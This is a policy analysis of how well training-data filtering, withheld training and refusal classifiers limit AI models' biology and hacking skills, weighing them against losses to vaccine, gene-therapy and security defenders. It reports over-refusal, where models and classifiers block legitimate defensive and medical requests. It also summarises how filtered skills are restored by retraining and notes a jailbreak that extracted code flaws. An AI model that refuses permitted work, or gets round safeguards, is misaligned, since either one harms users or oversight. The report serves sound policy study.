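Evo 2 remained useful for other medical work. BioNews reports that it predicted the effects of certain human mutations, including variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1, with more than 90% accuracy. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes how researchers trained the model further and used it to design working bacteriophages, which could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. The makers preserved this medical use of virus design by filtering viruses according to what they infect.

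Later studies restored part of the missing skill. Black and colleagues trained the model further on genomes of human-infecting viruses, then tested how well it predicted which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not in its training data, escape immunity. The model scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while a purpose-built tool scored 0.8. The model also predicted the genomes of other viruses outside its training data slightly better than before, but not significantly better than a version trained further only on bacteriophages. These results are evidence of a modest recovery from a small amount of data.

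*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested further training and direct readings of Evo 2's internal activations. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, which summarizes that work, concludes that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. Evo 2 never saw the excluded genomes, so any such knowledge presumably comes from related sequences that stayed in the training data.

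Nobody has released an Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, so these studies can't show how much skill the model lost through the omission or what share of it was regained. Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran that comparison on protein models instead, training versions of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the unfiltered models improved greatly as they grew, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

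Further training on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model, and performance on non-viral proteins fell only slightly. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The necessary data are mostly public, which makes restoration easier here than it would be for an attacker who had to collect specialist text to retrain a language model.

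GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering dangerous material out of training data slows or deters attackers without blocking them. Restoring a missing skill has historically taken time and expertise, but AI agents that can write and run the necessary code may reduce the need for both.

### Vaccine and antiviral research

Black and colleagues warn that limiting what models can do with viruses may also hold back work such as designing antigens, the parts of a vaccine that train the immune system. This work is most urgent during an epidemic. They treated predicting immune escape as a skill open to misuse, but it would also help health authorities choose vaccine strains.

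The experiments on protein models suggest that the losses would be uneven. In the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues found the clearest damage in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Agreement with laboratory measurements fell by 0.34 for retroviruses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. The unfiltered models were also most accurate on retroviruses, so accuracy there had the furthest to fall. A filter meant to prevent a pandemic could therefore set back HIV research while hardly affecting predictions about influenza mutations.

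A developer could spare more research by leaving out only a few especially dangerous virus families. When the researchers excluded only some viruses, most of the damage stayed within the excluded families. But the most dangerous viruses are often those for which vaccines and drugs are most urgently needed, so even a narrow filter would affect valuable work.

How much researchers lose also depends on whether they can get the model's weights. If the weights are public, a well-equipped vaccine laboratory can restore the skill for about what an attacker would pay. The filter mostly affects people without the expertise to retrain a model, who may include amateur attackers but also doctors and small laboratories. If a company offers the model only as a service, outside researchers can't restore the skill without the company's help, so both the protection against attackers and the loss to legitimate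 research are likely to be larger.

Good substitutes reduce both the harm to beneficial uses and the protection against misuse that come from removing a skill. In Black and colleagues' test, the purpose-built tool predicted immune escape much better than the retrained Evo 2. Vaccine researchers and attackers who can use that tool both lose little when a general model lacks the skill. These studies measured predictions, not completed vaccines or successful attacks, so they don't show which reduction is larger.

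### Knowledge can be filtered, but general skill is part of the product

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns such knowledge from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as using toxic language, which don't depend on rare facts. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour.

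Reasoning and programming are even harder to filter out. A developer could delete papers on making viruses more transmissible without noticeably affecting most customers. But removing everything that helps a model find software flaws would mean deleting explanations of how computer memory works and a lot of ordinary code. The model would then be worse at writing programs, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

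GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't solve this problem. Roland and colleagues trained it on security research papers, while nearly all ordinary programming code went into the core. They showed that switching the module off makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but didn't test whether it makes the model worse at breaking into a network. Someone who can program well and reason about unfamiliar systems might find a flaw without having read those papers, and a model might too.

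General skill can also make up for missing knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about hazardous biology when given the relevant abstract, because they could still read and draw conclusions. A more capable model could do more with the same abstract, and the developer can't remove the ability to read and reason without ruining the product.

A capability tax would therefore affect hazardous biology knowledge and hacking skill very differently. Suppose the biology knowledge earns a profit-maximising developer $2 million, and filtering it out of the training data costs $830,000. The developer would filter if the tax exceeded about $2.8 million. If programming earns the same developer $3 billion, it would not give up programming to avoid a tax of $20 million, or even $500 million, on hacking skill. It would pay the tax or look for something narrower to leave out,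 such as the hacking exercises models practise on late in training, which Anthropic has left out for some Claude models.

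## Commercial models trained without hacking tasks, and rivals that have the skill

In 2026 Anthropic trained at least two Claude models without hacking exercises, withholding a dual-use skill although no tax prompted it to. Its more expensive Claude Mythos models were much better at hacking. By July the models trained without the exercises had nearly caught up with Mythos at finding software flaws but were still well behind at turning those flaws into working attacks. By then, other companies' models had much of the same skill.

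### What Anthropic left out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber skill during training, meaning to lower that skill more than others. The announcement contains no scores for a version without the reduction, so outsiders can't tell how much the attempt lowered the skill.

The next two models are clearer cases. In July, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* disclosed that the company had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic describes leaving out practice at hacking, but it doesn't claim to have removed text about computer security, the way the filtering experiments removed text about biology.

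The natural comparison is with Mythos Preview, from April, and Mythos 5, from June. Anthropic restricts who may use them, but it also sells the public Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps. A program may crash when it receives a malformed file, which reveals a flaw, but an attacker still has to design a file that makes the program obey instructions instead of crashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the models on several tests of these steps, all with safeguards off:

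- **OSS-Fuzz.** Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds automatically generated inputs to widely used free programs to make them crash. Anthropic's test uses about 830 starting points in 228 of these programs. The model gets a fully patched version and no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash that corrupts memory, and more as it gains control, up to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next.
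- **Firefox 147.** The model receives 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in this version of the browser. It has to turn one into an attack that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so success wouldn't be enough to take over a real user's computer.
- **ExploitBench.** The model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, along with the patches that fixed them. The test awards up to 16 points for the stages between triggering a flaw and running any code the attacker likes.

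The table adds results for the two April models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8:

| Model | Released | OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | Firefox: attempts with a full exploit | ExploitBench: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | – | 0 | 1.2% | 3.7 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.6 |
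| Mythos 5 | June | 80% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.8 |
| Opus 5 | July | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.1 |

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it produced far fewer complete exploits on Firefox. The gap on OSS-Fuzz, 4 against 13, is weaker evidence because the numbers are small. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 20. The gap was narrower on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, Mythos 5 produced 132, and Opus 4.8 produced two.

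A tax authority's choice of test would therefore greatly affect the size of the tax. At $1 million per percentage point, the tax on Opus 5 would be $36 million lower than the tax on Mythos 5 if it were based on full Firefox exploits, but only $0.6 million lower if it were based on the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any score.

### Attacks on whole networks

The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

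The first simulation, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a company network. The Decoder says it has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts. The second, "Doing Life", adds antivirus software and other basic protections. Opus 5 got through 22 of 23 steps, one more than any earlier model, though it completed fewer on average than the Mythos models. In the third, an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 succeeded.

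These results may differ from the Firefox results because the networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get through them by searching patiently and combining known weaknesses, without inventing a difficult new exploit. Any model that is good at long computing tasks is likely to be good at this, whether or not it was trained on hacking tasks.

The simulated networks also had no defenders. CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, includes monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees of varying alertness. On nine of its challenges, Opus 5 had an average success rate of 33.7%, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's advantage may therefore matter more against defended targets, although nine challenges is a small sample.

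### Whether withholding caused the gap

These results may mean that withholding hacking tasks from training delays a model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them. Finding flaws depends on reading code closely, which a developer will teach anyway, while building an exploit requires tricks that programmers rarely need. If so, withholding would suit a capability tax well, because defenders would keep most of their ability to find flaws while attackers would lose help with building exploits, which is the harder step.

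Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits probably isn't just a weakness at programming. It beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software engineering, and on another coding test it came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5.

But Mythos 5 is probably also a larger model. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5, and the security writer Bruce Schneier describes Mythos Preview as very expensive to run. A larger model may be better at the longest and most obscure tasks even with the same training. Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 in biology research, and Anthropic doesn't attribute that gap to withheld training in its announcement. It also doesn't say there how much hacking practice Mythos 5 had. If Mythos 5 had little, the gap in hacking skill must come from something else.

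Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that avoiding the relevant training only partly explains the model's weakness on the most dangerous tasks. That seems about right, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of the weakness it explains.

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 make a better comparison, because they have the same price and Anthropic says it avoided training either one on cyber tasks. In the eight weeks between their releases, full Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model's greater general capability. The Decoder reports that AISI also sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy.

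Anthropic says Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from June, was also not optimised for cyber tasks. It produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and had a success rate of only 3.3% on CyScenarioBench. Three models without targeted hacking practice therefore ranged from 0 to 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench. General skill clearly matters a great deal, whatever the effect of withholding that practice.

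Anthropic could separate the two effects by training a copy of Opus 5 on the missing exercises and running the tests again. If Firefox exploits rose from 52% to nearly 88%, the missing practice would explain most of the gap, but if they rose to only 55%, it would explain very little. The experiment would also show how much training someone who stole the model would need to restore the skill. Anthropic has published no such comparison.

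### Opus 5.5 and the newest models

The gap between the two lines soon closed. On its release in early September, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test that Anthropic reported. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on all of its cyber tests.

It is unclear whether Opus 5.5 is another case of withholding. In the executive summary for Opus 5, Anthropic described that model as not specifically trained for cyber tasks. The summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention the subject.

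If Anthropic again left out the exercises, general progress made up for their absence within two months of Opus 5's release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so its hacking skill may have improved along with its other skills. If Anthropic put the exercises back, it stopped withholding the skill and relied on safeguards that block dangerous requests. Either way, an Opus model could match the original Mythos Preview at finding flaws less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, and at writing exploits less than six months after.

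The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and also share one underlying model. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a further improvement in finding flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the system card's training section. In the Opus 5 card, that section covers data sources and general methods but not hacking exercises, so readers couldn't tell from an unchanged version whether Anthropic had used them.

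Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, released in September, was the first mid-range Claude model with the cyber safeguards that the company had reserved for its best models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*. This suggests that Anthropic didn't expect weaker hacking skill alone to keep the model safe.

### How quickly rivals offered the same skill

Mythos Preview's skill was rare for only a few weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better on AISI's expert-level tasks than Mythos Preview, which averaged 68.6%. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete The Last Ones, though it succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts. By mid-May it was already generally available, as Schneier pointed out in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*

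Similar scores on cyber benchmarks don't prove that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally dangerous. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks set up in advance, and a model might be better at choosing targets or persisting with a search than its scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses sceptics who pointed to the two models' similar results on a range of these benchmarks.

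Schneier also reports that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos results with smaller, cheaper models. This is better evidence that small models can analyse flaws than that they can replace Mythos, because confirming a known flaw in one file is far easier than finding it among thousands of files. Once Anthropic has announced a flaw, another team knows it exists and may know roughly where to look. Schneier doesn't say how much help Aisle's models had. If small models could replace Mythos, the skill would be much easier to obtain.

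Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are the more serious problem for a tax because nobody can recall them or keep their safeguards in place. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

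One of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June and matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on AISI's short tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached the same estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

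Its safeguards offered little protection. CAISI found that they allowed the model to help develop exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

Other tests put open-weight models closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at roughly half the running cost. In late November, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had solved 22 of 100 web-security exercises and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21. This result deserves less weight than the government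 tests because BB Arena sells security training data to AI developers, and refusals may have lowered the scores of models with safeguards.

Open-weight models may lag by more than four months in writing difficult exploits. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, but even the later Opus 4.7 produced full Firefox exploits in only 1.2% of attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 70.8%. An attacker who needed to write such exploits in June would probably have gained little from downloading GLM-5.2. If the usual lag holds, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's level between August and November, but no test described here has measured an open-weight model on Firefox.

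Withholding the skill might itself lengthen the lag. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, had trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If they are right, part of the skill in open-weight models comes from American models, and developers couldn't copy it from a model that lacked it. Withholding would help only if every model that developers could easily copy from lacked the skill or refused requests to use it.

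### Plausible values of displacement

Nobody has counted the attackers who switch models when one of them lacks a skill, so any value for displacement is a judgement. The evidence from 2026 makes values like these plausible:

| What developers withhold | Share of harm that moves elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A hacking skill that open-weight models already have | 0.9 or more |
| New exploit-writing skill, withheld by one company while a rival sells it | 0.6 to 0.9 |
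| New exploit-writing skill, withheld by every leading US company | 0.2 to 0.5 at first |

The middle row describes Anthropic's position after GPT-5.5 appeared. Its range is wide because a rival's safeguards may stop some of the attackers who switch to its model. The last row is closer to what a US capability tax might achieve. Its share isn't zero because many attackers don't need the newest exploits. They can break into poorly maintained networks with older models, or find a flaw with one model and write the exploit with another.

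These values also change quickly. Return to the example of a model that would do $100 million of harm in a year, where removing the skill costs $40 million in lost uses and $5 million in engineering, and restoration brings back a quarter of the harm that doesn't move elsewhere. Suppose displacement is 0.3 for five months, until open-weight models catch up, and 0.9 for the rest of the year:

| Period | Harm prevented | Beneficial use lost |
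|---|---|---|
| First five months | $22m | $17m |
| Last seven months | $4m | $23m |

Over the year, withholding the skill prevents $26 million of harm and costs $45 million, including engineering. If the developer instead taught the model the skill after five months, the benefits and costs of withholding it until then would each be about $22 million, not counting the later training. A tax on hacking skill would therefore have to fall as open-weight models caught up, or developers would keep withholding a skill that attackers could get from those models.

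The example probably overstates the later losses, because defenders can download the same models.

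## What defenders and medical researchers gain, and lose when requests are blocked

The $40 million of lost beneficial use in these examples is an assumption. For software, public data now give some idea of what defenders could lose. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source programs for flaws and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 suspected flaws, and Anthropic knew of 629 repairs. There is much less public evidence in biology, and most of it concerns what happens when a company blocks researchers' requests.

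### From a suspected flaw to a repair

The models first produce candidates, which are crashes or guesses that a weakness exists. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce a candidate and, if it is real, writes a report for the program's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers unchecked, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the numbers of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of candidates at that time:

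| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that security firms reviewed | – | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | – | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | – | 3,635 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic queues the most serious candidates first, so the share could be lower among the 31,590 that no firm has reviewed.

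Only 1,862 of the reports sent by November had been through a firm's review. That leaves about 4,100 confirmed flaws that Anthropic hadn't reported this way. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many real flaws.

The number of reports without a known patch tripled in five months, from 1,499 to 4,458. In May, Anthropic said there were few patches because many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some were probably false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't notice every fix, but a large backlog remains.

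Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws first. By late May they had patched 75 of roughly 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%), and about 2% of the rest. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out when it began this work that many open-source projects depend on small teams or volunteers without security staff.

If every open report needed two weeks of one person's work, clearing the backlog would take roughly 180 person-years, or $36 million at $200,000 per person-year. This estimate is probably too high, because many reports are minor or mistaken, and the two-week average seems to measure elapsed time rather than labour. Still, the sum is small compared with what AI companies spend. A government that levied a capability tax could help defenders a lot by spending some of the revenue on maintainers.

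### Why an unrepaired flaw is a hazard

If one model can find a flaw in a program, another model of similar skill probably can too, and attackers will eventually have such a model. The longer a repair takes, the more chances they have to exploit the flaw.

Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a particular flaw. If the repair takes two weeks, the chance that they find the flaw before it is fixed is about 1%. If it takes a year, the chance is 22%. Once a skilled model is widely available, the monthly chance might rise to 10%, which would raise those figures to 5% for a two-week repair and 72% for a year-long one. Finding a flaw therefore protects people only if someone repairs it reasonably soon.

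A flaw remains dangerous after a patch is published, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each device stays exposed until its maker ships the new version and its owner installs it. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update.

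### Companies that repair their own code

Mozilla has paid staff who can fix the flaws a model finds in its Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two years* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox flaws in April, compared with about two dozen in a typical month until recently.

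The new model accounts for only part of the increase. According to Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*, Mozilla also credited better techniques for steering models and filtering out their mistakes, and said the work took "long days" over several months. Filtering matters because false reports take little effort to generate but a lot to check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop".

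The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of these flaws, so the gain was in speed and quantity. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that the flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If he is right, much of the benefit comes early, while defenders work through decades of old mistakes, and a tax that delayed the skill by a year would leave those mistakes in place a year longer. Defenders will still have to find the flaws that new code brings.

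Other companies report similar gains. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. About 50 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Nobody knows how many of these flaws would have led to an attack.

The dual-use penalty is therefore likely to be larger for companies like these than for volunteer projects. If a capability tax had halved the number of candidate vulnerabilities found in open-source code, maintainers would still have had far more than they could repair, while a company with idle engineers would have made fewer repairs. Volunteers could lose something too, because a better model produces fewer false alarms and can propose a fix with the report.

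Defenders also don't always need the most dangerous skill. Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skill, and the model almost never produced a full Firefox exploit. Yet in the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. A tax based on exploit writing would have been low for Opus 4.7. But Mythos Preview might have found many more flaws in the same code, as it did in Firefox.

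### Which medical uses depend on a taxed skill

Medical benefits can't be counted the way software patches can, because treatments take years to reach patients. Anthropic says its models are proposing new hypotheses and speeding up the development of treatments, but it is describing a product it sells. It is easier to identify which uses a tax would affect than to estimate how much they are worth.

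Some medical research requires making or studying dangerous pathogens or toxins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

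Gene therapy overlaps more directly with the tests. Many gene therapies carry DNA into a patient's cells inside the shell of AAV, a virus not known to cause disease. Researchers alter the shell to reach particular organs, and need to predict which altered shells will still hold DNA. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes that prediction, along with RNA sequence design, among the tests of whether a model could help create a novel biological weapon. If a tax used those tests, the tax on a model would rise as it became better at designing gene therapies.

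Companies that make DNA to order screen each request by comparing it with the sequences of known pathogens. A customer could disguise a dangerous gene by changing its sequence while preserving its function. To catch this, the screening software has to predict a gene's function from an unfamiliar sequence, and the customer could use the same kind of prediction to check that the disguised gene still works.

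Detecting an outbreak usually requires much less skill. Software can watch for an unusual rise in fevers at clinics, or for a known virus in sewage, without being able to design organisms. Recognising that an unfamiliar virus was engineered would be harder and would require skills closer to those the tests measure.

The table compares these uses with the software ones. The last column is a judgement about tests of the kind now in use.

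| Beneficial use | Skill it needs | Would a danger test count the skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a program | Reading code for weaknesses | Yes |
| Confirming that a flaw is real | Often, writing a working attack | Yes |
| Repairing a flaw | Ordinary programming | No |
| Choosing vaccine strains | Predicting how a virus escapes immunity | Yes |
| Designing antibodies or antiviral drugs | Molecular design | Often |
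| Improving gene therapies | Predicting which virus shells work | Yes |
| Screening DNA orders | Predicting what a sequence does | Probably |
| Detecting a known disease | Spotting patterns in health data | Rarely |
| Explaining a patient's test results | General medical knowledge | No |

Most of the public's medical and technical questions probably fall in the "No" and "Rarely" rows. A tax would mainly affect specialists, as long as developers could remove or block the taxed skills without affecting others.

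### Refusals in a student cyber-defence competition

Developers often can't block harmful requests without also blocking legitimate ones. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a mistake. To count refusals, the researchers searched the responses for phrases typical of flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too vague to use.

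| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user was a defender or had permission | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests with security-sensitive words were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them. System hardening had the highest refusal rate, though it is among the most defensive kinds of security work. It means closing off ways into a machine, for example by switching off unused services.

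Sensitive words explain only a small part of the refusals. The overall rates imply that about 5% of requests contained a sensitive word, so roughly seven in eight refusals were of requests without one. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals statistically, a measure of each request's overall meaning scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitive words and claims of permission together scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused whatever resembled an attack, which affects defenders because they have to discuss attacks.

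Models refused requests more often when users said they had permission. When the researchers reworded those requests to leave out the statement, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between different requests, because the task stayed the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often pretend to have permission, so models may have learned to treat the claim as suspicious. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both a sensitive word and a claim of permission, but there were only about ten of these, judging by the published rates.

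When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it, but an AI agent responding to a break-in may fail at that step. Attackers can use a model that refuses less.

Of the three 2024 models in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's downloadable Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Newer models themselves refuse far less often. In Anthropic's own tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. Those tests cover many subjects besides security, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the competition's. They also leave out the separate screening systems that now do much of the blocking.

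### Screening systems and the safety margin

Fable 5 had the lowest refusal rate in those tests, yet security researchers complained about it as soon as it came out in June. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

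Those blocks came from classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and responses. Anthropic sorts security work into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Penetration testing and exploit development are "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers also block even though security professionals do this work every day. Anthropic also keeps a "safety margin" between the high-risk and benign groups, in which it knowingly blocks many harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

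Widening a classifier's safety margin can block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a company receives a million security requests and 1% are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others will block 9,500 harmful requests and 49,500 legitimate ones. If the company widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99% but wrongly flags 15%, it blocks another 400 harmful requests and another 99,000 legitimate ones, or about 250 more requests from defenders for each additional one from an attacker. That might be worthwhile if the attackers wanted to start a pandemic, but probably not if most of them wanted to steal passwords.

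How much a defender loses when a request is blocked depends on what help is available instead. Fable 5.1, released in September, usually passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Fable 5.1's underlying model found some flaw in 78.7% of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz targets, about twice Opus 4.8's share. A defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 therefore still gets help, though it is noticeably worse.

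In a more drastic case, a US government order temporarily took Fable 5 off the market after Amazon researchers found a way to make it reveal flaws in code. More than 100 security experts signed a letter saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The signatories know the work well, but several run or work for companies that sell security products, and their letter does not measure what defenders lost.

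### Source code and compiled programs

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it began letting all users search source code for flaws but continued to block searches of compiled programs. Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are usually all that a software company ships. People who maintain a program have its source code, while outsiders who want to break into a commercial product often have only the compiled version, so the form of the program is a clue to who is asking.

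Anthropic reports that Opus 5 blocked far fewer defensive searches than Fable 5, but only slightly fewer searches of compiled programs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions overall. In September, Anthropic extended the same permission to Fable 5.1, which still blocked more harmless work than Opus 5.

Access to source code reveals least about a requester's intent when the software is open source, because anyone can read the code, including attackers. Open-source software also has the longest repair backlog. A hospital that wants to check a medical device often has no source code, so its request would be blocked. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons.

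Anthropic's second test is whether other models can find the same flaws. The company tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no widely available model could find, but considers it beneficial to allow the search if many models could. This matches the argument that a skill adds less risk once rivals offer it. The policy also denies defenders the newest part of the skill before attackers have it, which is when defenders would benefit most.

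A tax on the service could use the same distinction, with a higher rate for models that let the public search compiled programs. This would hardly be possible with a tax on the model. Testers could measure the two skills separately, but a developer would have trouble removing one and keeping the other, since both depend on understanding how programs fail.

### What biologists lost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

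Scientists soon complained about blocked requests. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The same article mentions a user who wanted help with laboratory management software. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who mocked the model for refusing to help people working on AI for cancer. These complaints show what kinds of work the classifiers blocked, but not how often, because people whose requests go through rarely post about it.

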